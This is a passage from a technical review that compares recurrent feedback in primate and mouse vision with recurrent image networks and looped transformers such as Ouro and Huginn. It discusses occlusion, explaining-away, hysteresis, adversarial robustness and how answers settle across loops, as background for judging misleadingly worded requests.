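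Recurrence evidently helps even when nothing is hidden. People answered correctly about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, and guessing would give 50%. For clear objects, the first sweep seems to be enough for a fairly good answer, and later processing improves it. The natural backgrounds may explain why Xie and colleagues found an effect and Rajaei and colleagues did not.

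In *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking*, Silverstein (2015) simulated the visual cortex and concluded that a mask may suppress the target's signal on its way up as well as interrupt feedback. If so, a mask might impair recognition of an occluded object more simply because that object's upward signal is already weaker. Xie and colleagues answer a related objection, that the mask merely made the signal noisier. They show that the early mask left plenty of readable object information, which makes that explanation of their results unlikely. They also acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between types of recurrence.

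Magnetic pulses can disrupt a chosen area more directly. In a study that Wyatte and colleagues describe, researchers applied pulses to V1 and V2 while people judged whether a picture contained an animal. Pulses 90 to 210 milliseconds after the picture appeared made people less accurate. IT had usually begun to respond by then, so the lower areas must still have been contributing. They could have been receiving feedback or sending late upward signals from low-contrast parts of the picture. Wyatte and colleagues think the second explanation is unlikely for clear pictures, because the low-contrast parts contain little of the useful information.

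Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that evidence from delays and masking strongly suggests recognising occluded objects involves processing extended over time, but does not prove that the processing is recurrent.

### Switching off higher areas

The most direct test of top-down recurrence is to turn off a higher area and record from a lower one. Hupé and colleagues did this in monkeys by cooling area MT, which sends signals back to V1, V2 and V3. As Wyatte and colleagues recount, neurons in all three lower areas then fired much less in response to moving bars. The loss was greatest when the bars were hard to see, such as at very low contrast.

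Cooling MT removed top-down input without changing the visual stimulus, so the experiment provides much better evidence for feedback than a delay or a mask does. The recordings show that feedback strengthens the response to a faint bar. They don't show that feedback improves object recognition, because a stronger response doesn't necessarily mean a better interpretation.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to inactivate parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area outside the visual system proper, to test whether it supplied the late signals that some images seem to require. Wehrheim and Kar, summarising the causal evidence in a later conference abstract, report that inactivating this area made monkeys worse at recognising objects and made the objects harder to identify from activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The losses were larger for challenging images, in which objects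 become identifiable from IT activity only late. This is the strongest evidence that top-down signals help the brain recognise hard images in particular.

Wehrheim and Kar point out that nobody has a computational account of what the prefrontal cortex contributes to recognition. It might send IT a signal about what the object might be, or it might do something less specific, such as direct attention. *The Effects of Prefrontal Cortex Inactivation on Object Responses* shows that the second possibility is plausible. Researchers inactivated parts of the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that guides eye movements and spatial attention, while monkeys searched for objects. This changed both object responses in IT and the monkeys' performance. The effect depended on where the object was and was strongest when distracting objects surrounded it. Feedback of this kind could help the brain select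 the right part of a scene without carrying information about what is there.

### Knowing what to look for

A photograph reduced to patches of pure black and white often looks like meaningless blotches. After seeing the original photograph, most people recognise the object in the blotches at once and find it hard to stop seeing it. Knowing what a blurred picture shows can have the same effect. The degraded picture hasn't changed, so the difference must come from what the viewer has learned.

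This effect shows that knowledge can change how someone sees an image, but it doesn't show which path the knowledge takes through the brain. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* gives some evidence on timing, using partly hidden shapes that could continue behind the object in front in more than one way. Learning names for particular objects influenced how people recognised such shapes and changed one of the EEG waves that follow an image. In a second study, the two earliest waves depended only on the shape's structure, while a later one also depended on knowledge.

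Wyatte and colleagues date the first sweep to about 100 milliseconds and the quick exchanges between neighbouring visual areas to about 150 to 200 milliseconds. Learned knowledge therefore seems to come in after both. It may reach those visual areas through feedback, or it may affect only the final interpretation.

Knowledge about the rest of a scene can also help. A person who sees an animal behind a fence can attribute its missing stripes to the fence rather than to an unfamiliar species. Once the viewer has recognised the covering object, the odd features of the covered one need no other explanation. Kang and colleagues call this "explaining-away" and found signs of it in an experiment on people and in artificial networks with recurrent connections.

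### When the brain fills in something that is not there

Wyatte and colleagues suggest how feedback could fill in the hidden parts of an object. Suppose only the wheels of a bicycle are visible. Some of the IT neurons that respond to bicycles become active and send signals down to neurons for features that usually accompany such wheels, including handlebars and a saddle. Those neurons respond even though the features are missing from the image, and their activity strengthens the response to "bicycle" in IT.

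Feedback helps if there really is a bicycle behind the obstacle. If the wheels belong to a pushchair, the same steps would add handlebars and a saddle that don't exist. Some well-known illusions seem to work this way. In the Kanizsa triangle, three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle on top of them, with edges even where the page is blank.

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) studied illusory edges in mice. Their experiment separates top-down from lateral recurrence unusually well. About 4% of the neurons in the V1 layers they imaged responded when pieces of an image were arranged to suggest a bar, but not when the same pieces were rearranged so that the bar disappeared. These neurons appeared to receive more input from higher visual areas than did neurons that responded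 to the visible pieces. Earlier studies had found that silencing one of those higher areas weakened V1's response to illusory edges.

The researchers then used light to activate the illusory-bar neurons, about 18 at a time, while the mice saw no image. They had trained a classifier to tell from V1 activity which of four images a mouse was seeing, and now applied it only to neurons they had not stimulated. It picked the matching illusory image about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It was right about 48% of the time with real images, so activating a few neurons had recreated much of the pattern it could detect. Activating neurons for the visible pieces did not spread a recognisable pattern through V1.

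Shin and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recurrence work in sequence. Higher areas infer the bar and send that inference down to a small group of V1 neurons, which spread it laterally to their neighbours. Shin and colleagues think this reinforces activity that matches what the brain expects.

The experiment shows that recurrent circuits can produce the neural pattern for an object that is not there. The researchers measured neural activity and had no report of what the mice perceived, so the experiment does not show that the mice saw a bar. They also did not vary how strongly the mice expected a bar, so the study cannot show how often strong expectations mislead. It does show that reinforcing an expectation is different from checking it, so feedback that completes a correct guess could also entrench a wrong one.

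### What carries over to language models

In nearly all of these experiments, the degraded image has a correct answer. The researcher knows that the hidden object is a camel, and enough of it is visible for a viewer to work that out. Ambiguous requests that can be resolved, such as the question about killing a Python process, also have a correct answer. Explaining-away is a helpful comparison for these requests, because once a reader recognises the topic as computing, the word "kill" no longer needs a violent explanation.

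Even so, a misleading request differs from an occluded object, because occlusion removes evidence. Every word of the Python question is present, and the difficulty lies in combining the words correctly. Kar and colleagues' challenge images are a closer match, since many of them contained enough information for monkeys to identify the object easily, yet AlexNet failed on them. Visible properties such as occlusion predicted the delay poorly, so an alarming word may also be a poor sign that a request needs more processing.

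These experiments include no counterpart to an underdetermined request. A fair equivalent would be to show people a photograph of a kitchen knife and ask whether its owner plans to cook with it or hurt someone. The partly hidden shapes with several possible completions come closest, but people learned something between tests in that work, which corresponds to giving a language model more context. The work on illusions also suggests that a model that keeps reprocessing an underdetermined request might settle more firmly on one guess about the user without better grounds for it, though nobody has tested whether reprocessing has this effect.

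The brain may also need recurrence because the route from V1 to IT has only a few main stages, whereas an ordinary language model has dozens of layers. Kar and colleagues estimate that their 30-millisecond delay is enough time for at least two more stages. They suggest that recurrent circuits may do the same job as additional layers, by transforming the first response further until the object is easy to identify. If they are right, their results fit equally well with the feedback hypothesis and with the rival explanation that loops help only by adding depth. The cooling and prefrontal experiments are better evidence for feedback itself. They show that the brain uses top-down signals, but not that a deeper system without those signals would do worse.

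The experiments test recognition, so the analogy supports a prediction about harm recognition but not about refusal. Stopping a looped model after fewer loops would be the closest equivalent to a visual mask. If the analogy holds, a probe for harmfulness should then lose more accuracy on misleadingly worded requests than on plain ones.

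## Recurrent vision networks compared with deeper ones

If recurrence in the brain only makes up for a small number of stages, a deep enough network should perform as well without it. Researchers can't add layers to a monkey's visual cortex, but they can train artificial networks with and without recurrent connections on the same pictures and compare their errors. In such comparisons, recurrent networks have usually beaten feedforward networks with a similar number of parameters, but much deeper feedforward networks have come close to the best recurrent ones.

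### Unrolling a recurrent network

In a feedforward network, each layer's state depends only on the layer below. In a recurrent network, it can also depend on what the network computed one step earlier. If h(t, m) is the state of layer m at step t, and h(t, 0) is the picture, then

h(t, m) = f( U h(t, m−1) + L h(t−1, m) + D h(t−1, m+1) ),

where f is a simple nonlinear function and U, L and D are the weights of the upward, lateral and top-down connections into that layer. At the first step the last two terms are zero.

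Because each step depends only on the picture and the previous step's results, one can "unroll" the network by writing out its steps in order as the layers of a long feedforward network. If a network has N layers, its last layer feeds back to its first, and it runs for T steps, the unrolled network is N × T layers deep, and every group of N layers has the same weights. With only lateral connections, the depth is N + T − 1, because each extra step lengthens the longest path from picture to answer by just one layer. For example, a two-layer network that runs for four steps is eight layers deep with top-down connections and five with lateral connections alone.

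A recurrent network therefore cannot compute anything that a deep enough feedforward network couldn't, but it can need much less storage. In an image network, a typical connection from 32 features to 32 others through 3 × 3 filters has 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights. A recurrent network stores these weights once, however many steps it runs, while an ordinary deep network needs a new set for each layer.

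Sharing weights also pushes training towards iterative solutions, in which the same operation is useful at every step. Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021), in *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, suspect that this is the main reason recurrent networks do well. They compare sharing weights across steps with the way image networks use the same filters at every position in a picture. A recurrent network can also run for more steps on a hard picture without retraining, although the extra steps may not help.

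### Equal size, unequal computation

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017) ran an early test in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*. Two tasks used computer-generated digits in a single font and size, so that a digit was hard to read only if something covered it. In one, up to 50 fragments of other digits lay over the target. In the other, three to five digits overlapped and the network had to name them all. A third task added random noise to handwritten digits. All the networks had two hidden layers. The recurrent ones ran for four steps and received the same picture at each step.

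Recurrent connections add parameters, so the researchers also made two larger versions of the feedforward network, one with twice as many features and one with 5 × 5 filters instead of 3 × 3. The table gives error rates for the hardest version of each task.

| Network | Parameters | 50 fragments | Five digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 75.6% | 19.6% | 39.0% |
| Feedforward, twice the features | 38,218 | 68.5% | 16.5% | 35.2% |
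| Feedforward, larger filters | 26,794 | 29.6% | 14.0% | 17.4% |
| Top-down connections | 19,114 | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.7% |
| Lateral connections | 28,330 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 9.3% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

The number of parameters does not explain these results, since the network with the most parameters was one of the worst. But larger filters, which let each unit take in more of the picture at once, removed more than half of the plain network's errors under heavy debris. Recurrence also widens each unit's view, because neighbouring units pass information to each other, so some of its benefit may come from this and not from repeated processing. On the overlapping digits, top-down connections alone did worse than larger filters.

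Another result suggests that recurrence helped specifically with the debris. Spoerer and colleagues took the networks trained on heavy debris and tested them on uncovered digits. The feedforward network with larger filters made errors on only 0.3% of these pictures, fewer than any recurrent network, so it had learned the digits well and its difficulty was with the debris.

The study did not include a deeper feedforward network. Its comparison was roughly fair in parameter count but unfair in computation, because the recurrent networks performed four steps of computation and the feedforward networks performed one.

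### Deeper feedforward networks

Ernst and colleagues added a feedforward network with four layers instead of two. When both were trained on single pictures of digits, it had 28,394 parameters, the same number as their network with lateral connections. Each picture showed a target with two other objects in front of it. The objects were handwritten digits, clothes or items from a more realistic set of 79 household objects.

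Which network did best depended on where the target was. When digits appeared at random positions, the deeper network had an error rate of 33.8%, compared with 25.2% for the network with lateral connections and 24.5% for the one with both lateral and top-down connections. When the target digit was always in the centre, the deeper network did best, with 16.0% errors against 18.0% for lateral connections and 17.3% for both. It also did best on the household items, which were always centred.

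Ernst and colleagues think the deeper network learned which parts of a centred object usually stay visible, while the recurrent networks learned a more general way to handle occlusion. That is plausible, but the recurrent networks again ran for four steps. The researchers considered a fully unrolled network with separate weights as a control but decided against it because it would have far more parameters.

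Kang and colleagues accepted that mismatch and included much larger feedforward networks among the 23 they trained. Each picture showed two items, such as a boot and a pullover, with one covering 50% to 75% of the other, and the networks had to name both. The researchers calculated each network's computational depth, the largest number of layers that information passes through between picture and answer, counting repeats.

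Accuracy rose with computational depth up to a depth of about eight and then levelled off, but it was only weakly related to the number of parameters. A recurrent network limited to one step did worse than every feedforward network, even though it had as many parameters as the versions that ran for longer. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers beat most of the recurrent networks and almost matched the best one, which ran for ten steps, but it needed many more parameters. At equal parameter counts, the recurrent networks were far more accurate.

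The researchers also trained a version of the twelve-layer network in which some layers shared weights, as they would in an unrolled recurrent network. It was slightly less accurate than the version with separate weights. Repeating the same operation therefore gave no advantage at the same depth, which counts against the suggestion that iterative solutions are inherently better. Iterative solutions may still be easier to learn with fewer parameters or less data.

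None of this favours top-down connections in particular. Kang and colleagues tried many arrangements of them, but a lot were hard to train and performed poorly. The four they reported were competitive with networks whose only recurrence was within layers. In Spoerer and colleagues' debris test, networks with lateral connections outperformed those with top-down ones, despite being shallower when unrolled.

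### Explaining-away

The deep feedforward network was nearly as accurate overall, but the recurrent networks had learned to use the front object to identify the one behind it. Kang and colleagues compared networks trained to name only the hidden object with networks trained to name both. Almost all the recurrent networks identified the hidden object better when they had to name the front one a step earlier. Feedforward networks, which named both at the same time, did slightly worse on the hidden object than when it was their only task.

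The order of naming seems to matter, beyond any general training benefit from having an extra item to name. Naming the hidden item first did not make recurrent networks better at naming the front one, which was fully visible, so there was nothing to explain away. Networks that named the front item first also did better on the hidden item than networks of the same computational depth that named the hidden item first.

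To test whether information about the front item was responsible, the researchers replaced a recurrent network's hidden state between its two steps. The new state came from the same network, which had produced it for a picture with the same hidden item but a different front item. Accuracy on the hidden item fell, most of all when they replaced the state of the lower layers, while accuracy on the front item barely changed.

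This shows that the network used what it had computed about the obstacle, but not that early layers benefited from later ones, as the feedback hypothesis requires, because this network had no top-down connections. After one step, its lower layers held only what they had computed from the picture themselves.

Explaining-away does not strictly need recurrence either. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that named the front item at a middle layer and the hidden item at a later one. These networks identified the hidden item better than networks with the reverse order, even though both identified it at the same depth. The advantage came from having information about the front item in time to use it. Recurrence is a natural way to arrange this, but a suitably trained deep network can do it too.

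A larger recurrent network, designed to resemble the primate visual system, showed the same effect on realistic scenes of furnished rooms. The advantage of naming the front object first shrank as the network ran for more steps but did not disappear.

People seem to use a similar strategy. In an online experiment, participants saw one object alone and then a scene in which one object partly hid another. They identified the hidden object 76.5% of the time if they had just seen the object in front, and 72.5% if they had seen an unrelated one. They also answered about 40 milliseconds faster when they had just seen the object in front. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks, so the result needs repeating with a more attentive group.

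### When an earlier interpretation persists

A recurrent network carries its state forward, so its mistakes can persist. In tests by Ernst and colleagues, recurrent networks changed their first answer on roughly a fifth of the occluded digits, and many of these changes were corrections. The networks also showed hysteresis, meaning that their answers depended on earlier pictures as well as the current one.

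To measure this, the researchers trained recurrent networks on ordinary handwritten digits, then tested them on 45 sequences in which one digit gradually turned into another over 40 frames, such as a 9 becoming a 4. Each sequence ran forwards and backwards. A network that classified each frame independently would switch between "9" and "4" at the same frame in both directions. The recurrent networks kept reporting the earlier digit for longer, and all 45 sequences produced some hysteresis.

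In about half of the sequences, the networks answered only with the two digits involved. In these sequences, the two switching points were about nine frames apart in networks with only lateral or only top-down connections, and about six frames apart in the network with both. A system that only lagged behind its input could not reproduce this pattern. The networks were trained only on still pictures, so the persistence came from learning to classify those.

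Hysteresis can help when the world changes slowly, because the object in view is probably the one that was there a moment ago. With an ambiguous request, the risk is that a model's first misreading persists through later steps that could have corrected it. The digit experiment does not show how often this would happen, because its evidence changed from frame to frame, whereas a prompt stays the same while a model processes it.

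### Feedback that predicts the layer below

Some networks use feedback for a more specific purpose, based on predictive coding. In this theory of the brain, each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and the prediction error corrects the higher area. Engineers hope that a network that checks its interpretation against the image in this way will be harder to fool.

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, built such a network, called CNN-F. It first classifies the picture in the normal way. It then runs downwards from its tentative answer to generate the low-level features that such an object should have. If h is the current set of low-level features and g is the generated set, the network updates

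h ← h + η (g − h),

where η sets how far the features move towards the prediction, and classifies again. The process repeats until the picture's features and the label roughly agree. Training penalises reconstructions that stray from the original features, which limits how far the network's expectations can override the picture.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, instead added feedback to two existing image classifiers. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only the new downward connections, which learned to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. By default, a layer's new state is 80% fresh input from below, 10% prediction from above and 10% its own previous state. A further small correction reduces the error in the layer's prediction of the layer below.

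Before any feedback steps, each of these networks gives the same answers as the original classifier, so any later change must come from those steps. Accuracy on pictures with random noise improved over successive steps, but accuracy on clean pictures fell slightly. The internal states for noisy pictures moved towards those for the clean versions, although the feedback connections had been trained only to reconstruct clean pictures.

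The benefit was narrower on a standard set of 19 kinds of corruption, not all of which are added noise. With the default settings, feedback reduced errors for several kinds of added noise but did not improve the overall score. The overall score improved only after Choksi and colleagues tuned the strength of the different connections. With a third family of classifiers, they struggled to find one setting that worked for every kind of noise. They did not compare the extra steps with extra feedforward layers.

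### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an adversary, who looks for the one change that causes a mistake. Robustness to noise depends on the average error over disturbances of a given size, while robustness to an adversary depends on the largest error that any of them can cause. If one in every thousand permitted changes to a picture makes a network misclassify it, the network will be right 99.9% of the time under random changes, but an adversary who can find one of the harmful changes will always succeed.

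Claims that feedback protects against adversaries have often relied on weak tests. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning* (2018), Springer, Strauss and colleagues tested a network with top-down feedback that distinguished photographs of one actress from those of other people. Adversarial pictures hardly affected it, but the researchers had made those pictures to fool a different network. A fair test uses an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, known as an adaptive attack.

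CNN-F was given a harder test on small colour photographs, after training that included adversarial pictures. Its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 48.9%, compared with 42.3% for the same kind of network without feedback. However, Huang and colleagues found that attacks on the whole repeated process were generally weaker than attacks on its first pass alone. An adversary who can take every step into account should do at least as well as one who considers only the first, so this result suggests that the attack on the full process could have been stronger and that the true accuracy may be below 48.9%.

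In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defences that do extra computation on each picture, such as cleaning it up or adjusting the network's internal states before answering. All nine were less robust than reported. Five had been added to a classifier that already resisted attacks fairly well, but none of them made it more robust, and four made it slightly worse. The nine defences took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the classifiers alone.

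The defence most similar to predictive feedback adjusted the activity of every layer to reduce a reconstruction error. It raised accuracy from 0% to 34.5% on pictures made to fool the underlying classifier. When Croce and colleagues designed an attack against the defence itself, accuracy fell to 5.6%.

CNN-F and Predify were not among the nine, so these results do not refute them, but the results do make the original adversarial tests weak evidence of robustness. Choksi and colleagues also describe their networks as far from the best defences. The evidence that recurrence helps against random noise is stronger. Spoerer and colleagues found a large benefit, although they had expected none.

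### What a fair test of language models must match

A fair test of a looped language model that applies 24 layers four times needs two ordinary models as controls, one with 24 layers and one with 96. The 96-layer model is not enough alone because it matches the looped model's computation but has far more parameters. If the looped model judged ambiguous requests better than the 24-layer model but no better than the 96-layer one, the benefit would be that it provides depth with fewer parameters. That could be very useful, but it would not support the feedback hypothesis. If the looped model beat both, the result would be harder to explain by depth alone.

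A third control could separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition. A model could apply layer 1 four times, then layer 2 four times, and so on, instead of running through all 24 layers and returning to the start. It would have the same number of parameters and layer updates as the usual loop, but no early layer would receive a later layer's output. If the usual loop did better on misleadingly worded requests after equal training, the most likely reason would be this feedback.

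The training must match too. Kang and colleagues criticise earlier vision studies that tested feedforward networks on occluded objects without training them on any. The equivalent mistake with language models would be to train only the looped model on misleading requests. Intermediate targets must also match, because feedforward networks also showed explaining-away once they had to name the front object at a middle layer. If the looped model is trained to make a prediction after every loop, the 96-layer control should be trained to make predictions after layers 24, 48 and 72 as well as at the end.

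## How looped transformers reuse their layers

Several research groups have released looped language models that could be used in such a test. All repeat a block of layers, but some feed the prompt into the block only once, while others feed it in again at every loop. This difference affects which early mistakes later loops can correct.

The basic idea dates from 2018, when Dehghani and colleagues proposed the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer over and over. Researchers began training looped language models on hundreds of billions of tokens much more recently. The two best-studied examples, Huginn and Ouro, are from 2025.

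### One token's path through Ouro and Huginn

Ouro-1.4B turns each token into a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, which its 24 layers update in turn. Layer 24's output then goes back into layer 1, and the model runs through all 24 layers three more times. After four loops, or 96 layer updates, it chooses the next token. Zhu and colleagues started training with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable. They made the larger Ouro-2.6B by duplicating the 24 layers, so it performs 192 updates.

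Looping lets layer 5 use layer 20's results, which it cannot do in an ordinary transformer. From the second loop onwards, layer 5's input has already passed through all 24 layers, for both the current token and earlier ones.

However, looping does not let a token's hidden state use information from later tokens. In "How do I kill a Python process?", the model computes the hidden state for "kill" without access to "Python", so that state is identical to the one in "How do I kill a person?", even after four loops. If extra loops correct a violent reading, they must do so in the hidden states of later tokens, such as "process" or the template tokens that follow the request.

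Attention relies on stored data about earlier tokens, and a looped model normally keeps a separate set for each loop. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the memory this requires grows in proportion to the number of loops, and that each loop also adds to the time per token. Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only one loop's data while Ouro-1.4B generated its reply. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems stayed at 78.9% when they kept the fourth loop's data but fell to 18.7% when they kept the first loop's. Later tokens evidently depend on what the later loops computed about earlier ones.

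Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only its middle layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, gave it two entry layers, a block of four repeated layers and two exit layers. A token's path has four stages:

1. The entry layers encode the prompt as a set of numbers, e.
2. The loop's hidden state starts as random numbers.
3. At each loop, the model combines the current state with e and passes the result through the four middle layers.
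4. After the last loop, the exit layers turn the state into word probabilities.

With 32 loops, this makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer updates. Training used a random number of loops each time, averaging about 32, so the model had to work at many loop counts.

Two failed attempts at training Huginn show that a model doesn't automatically use its loops. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the other, the block learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

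### Carry loops and re-read loops

Ouro is a carry loop. The prompt enters once, as the starting state h(0), and afterwards survives only in the hidden state. If f stands for everything the block does, the state after each loop is

h(k+1) = f(h(k)).

Huginn is a re-read loop, which receives the encoded prompt e every time:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), e).

An example with a single number shows why this matters. Suppose a re-read loop follows the rule h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) + e, with e = 1. From a start of 10, the state goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5. From −6, it goes to −2, 0, 1 and 1.5. Both sequences approach 2, the only number that the rule leaves unchanged, and each loop halves the remaining distance:

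h(k) − 2 = 0.5ᵏ (h(0) − 2).

After ten loops, less than a thousandth of the initial error remains, so a bad first state soon stops mattering.

Suppose a carry loop follows the rule h(k+1) = 0.5h(k) and starts with 1 unit of prompt information and 0.2 units of noise. After three loops, these have shrunk to 0.125 and 0.025. The noise stays one fifth the size of the prompt information however many times the loop runs.

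This illustration is simpler than a real network, where each block is nonlinear and works on thousands of numbers at once. Training can therefore make a carry loop strengthen useful information and suppress the rest. Real re-read loops resemble the example in one respect. When Geiping and colleagues started Huginn from several random states, its hidden states followed similar paths each time. Re-read loops also tolerate noise in the starting state far better than carry loops do.

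Re-reading e does not correct a mistake in it. If the entry layers produce 1.5 instead of 1, every starting value converges to 3. Likewise, the repeated block would re-read a misleading encoding of the prompt at every loop and would have to learn to compensate for it.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, used almost the same equation to explain why looped models are hard to train. They split the update into a simple part and a remainder, R, which contains the attention and feedforward steps:

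h(k+1) = A h(k) + B e + R(h(k), e).

A plays the role of 0.5 in the example. If it were 1.1, 32 loops would multiply the starting state by about 21, and a larger A would soon produce numbers too large to use. The learned A was 1 or more in training runs that failed and below 1 in those that succeeded. The researchers therefore built models, also called Parcae, that always keep A below 1. The version with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of general tests, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. However, it repeated the middle third of its layers eight times, which more than tripled its number of layer updates.

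### How soon an answer settles

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of looped models. It covers eight: Huginn, Parcae, four versions of Ouro, and two models that began as ordinary transformers. One of the two, LoopUS, is a carry loop made from Qwen3-1.7B. The other, Rec-OLMo, is a re-read loop from *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025). Rec-OLMo repeats the middle layers of an existing model as a block and keeps outer layers for entry and exit.

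After every loop, the researchers recorded the token each model ranked most likely to come next. They counted an answer token as settled once the model's top-ranked token stopped changing. On the prompt, where the true next token is known, they measured reading accuracy, the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Type | Loops in training | Loops in test | Answer tokens settled at loop 1 | Reading accuracy at first loop | At best loop | At last loop |
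|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 4 | 6 | 80% | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Carry | 4 | 6 | 76% | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 4 | 6 | 89% | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Carry | 4 | 6 | 85% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| LoopUS-1.7B | Carry | up to 20 | 20 | 33% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Parcae-1.3B | Re-read | 8 on average | 8 | 88% | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% |
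| Huginn-3.5B | Re-read | 32 on average | 16 | 33% | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 16 on average | 16 | 88% | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% |

In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens settled at the first loop. Later loops mostly increased the lead of a token that already ranked first. LoopUS settled nearly all its tokens by the second loop. Only Huginn settled gradually, taking 8 to 11 loops to reach 90% of its tokens.

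On a set that mixed harmful requests with XSTest's harmless ones, the same six models settled 61% to 85% of their answer tokens at the first loop, a smaller share for each model than on any other set. Later loops might matter more for safety judgments, or they might only change the wording more often, since replies to such requests can take many forms. These percentages are also averages over all tokens, so they are little evidence of when a model settles the first word of its reply, which often commits it to refusing or helping.

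Answers changed far more in a test where the right answer was often unclear. Zhu and colleagues asked Ouro-1.4B whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing. The model's answers after the second and fourth loops agreed on only 361 pairs. The answers hardly changed after the fourth loop.

Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model really updates its decision as it loops. But two sets of coin-flip answers would agree on about 500 pairs. Agreement well below that suggests the second and fourth loops leaned towards opposite answers, which is different from correcting individual mistakes. The agreement figures also don't show which loop was more accurate.

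### When more loops make things worse

Researchers call it "overthinking" when extra processing turns a right answer into a wrong one. Ouro overthinks when it runs for more loops than it did in training. The two base models read text most accurately at the third or fourth loop and less accurately at the fifth and sixth. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, follow the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro-1.4B scored 41.2% with one loop, 67.5% with four and 64.5% with eight.

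The Thinking models, which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on worked solutions to maths, coding and science problems, were worse at reading after the last loop than after the first. Between those loops, the 1.4B version corrected 7.0% of prompt tokens but spoiled 9.1%. Olszowiec and colleagues describe these models as getting worse with every loop, which is fair on average, but the 1.4B version read maths word problems and questions about a passage best at the fifth loop.

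Ouro-1.4B-Thinking got better at solving problems with more loops, even though it got worse at predicting the next word of the question. It solved 2% of a set of olympiad problems with one loop, 60% with two and 72% with four. Fine-tuning probably taught the later loops to work towards a solution, which has little to do with predicting the question's next word. Accuracy at predicting the words of a request is therefore a poor guide to how well a model understands it.

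These scores are also compatible with the finding that 76% of this model's answer tokens settle at the first loop, because Olszowiec and colleagues measured settling on replies that the model had already written using all its loops. If the model stops after one loop for every token, about a quarter of its choices may differ. Each different token changes the context for the rest of the reply, and many such changes would make a long calculation go wrong.

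Huginn kept improving for longer. It made 95% of its gain in reading accuracy by loops 8 to 10 and then levelled off. Between the first and last loops it corrected 19.1% of prompt tokens and spoiled 2.5%. The test stopped at 16 loops, half of Huginn's training average, so it does not show what happens beyond that average. Prairie and colleagues did run Parcae models for twice their average and found that the gains levelled off near it. Prediction error after T loops closely followed

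L(T) = L∞ + Z e^(−zT),

where L∞ is the error that remains however long the model runs, and Z and z are constants fitted to each model. (Here e is the mathematical constant, not the encoded prompt.) Each extra loop removes a fixed share of the error that looping can still remove, so the gains soon become tiny.

The models differ in their training as well as in whether they re-read the prompt, so comparing them doesn't show that re-reading prevents overthinking. Ouro used a fixed number of loops for most of its training, while the re-read models used random numbers. LoopUS is a carry loop that could stop after different numbers of loops, and it levelled off instead of declining. Varying the loop count in training may matter as much as access to the prompt.

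The hidden states often settle too. In all three re-read models, at least 98% of tokens had late steps less than a quarter the size of their early ones. Among the base Ouro models, this was true of at least 93% of tokens in the 2.6B model but only 10% to 19% in the 1.4B model. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) found that steps shrank within 5 to 10 loops in a small 12-layer model that repeated some of its middle layers. Moving to different layers changed the hidden state much more. Repeating a layer therefore seems to change the hidden state less than adding a new one would, which is some evidence that loops and layers are not interchangeable.

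### Hard problems and easy ones

The brain takes longer to process hard images, but looped models show little sign of working differently on hard problems. Olszowiec and colleagues tested them on maths problems at five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of times a model's top choice changed differed by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of hidden states that settled differed by less than three percentage points. The one exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where changes in the top choice rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

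Such averages can hide differences between individual tokens. Geiping and colleagues plotted how quickly Huginn's hidden states converged for each token of an unsafe question. They converged most slowly on the key part of the question, around the word "wronged". This would fit the idea that the model does more work on the harmful part of a request, but it is a single example, and the slow convergence may be due to unusual phrasing. Nobody has compared how quickly the states converge for misleadingly worded requests and plain ones.

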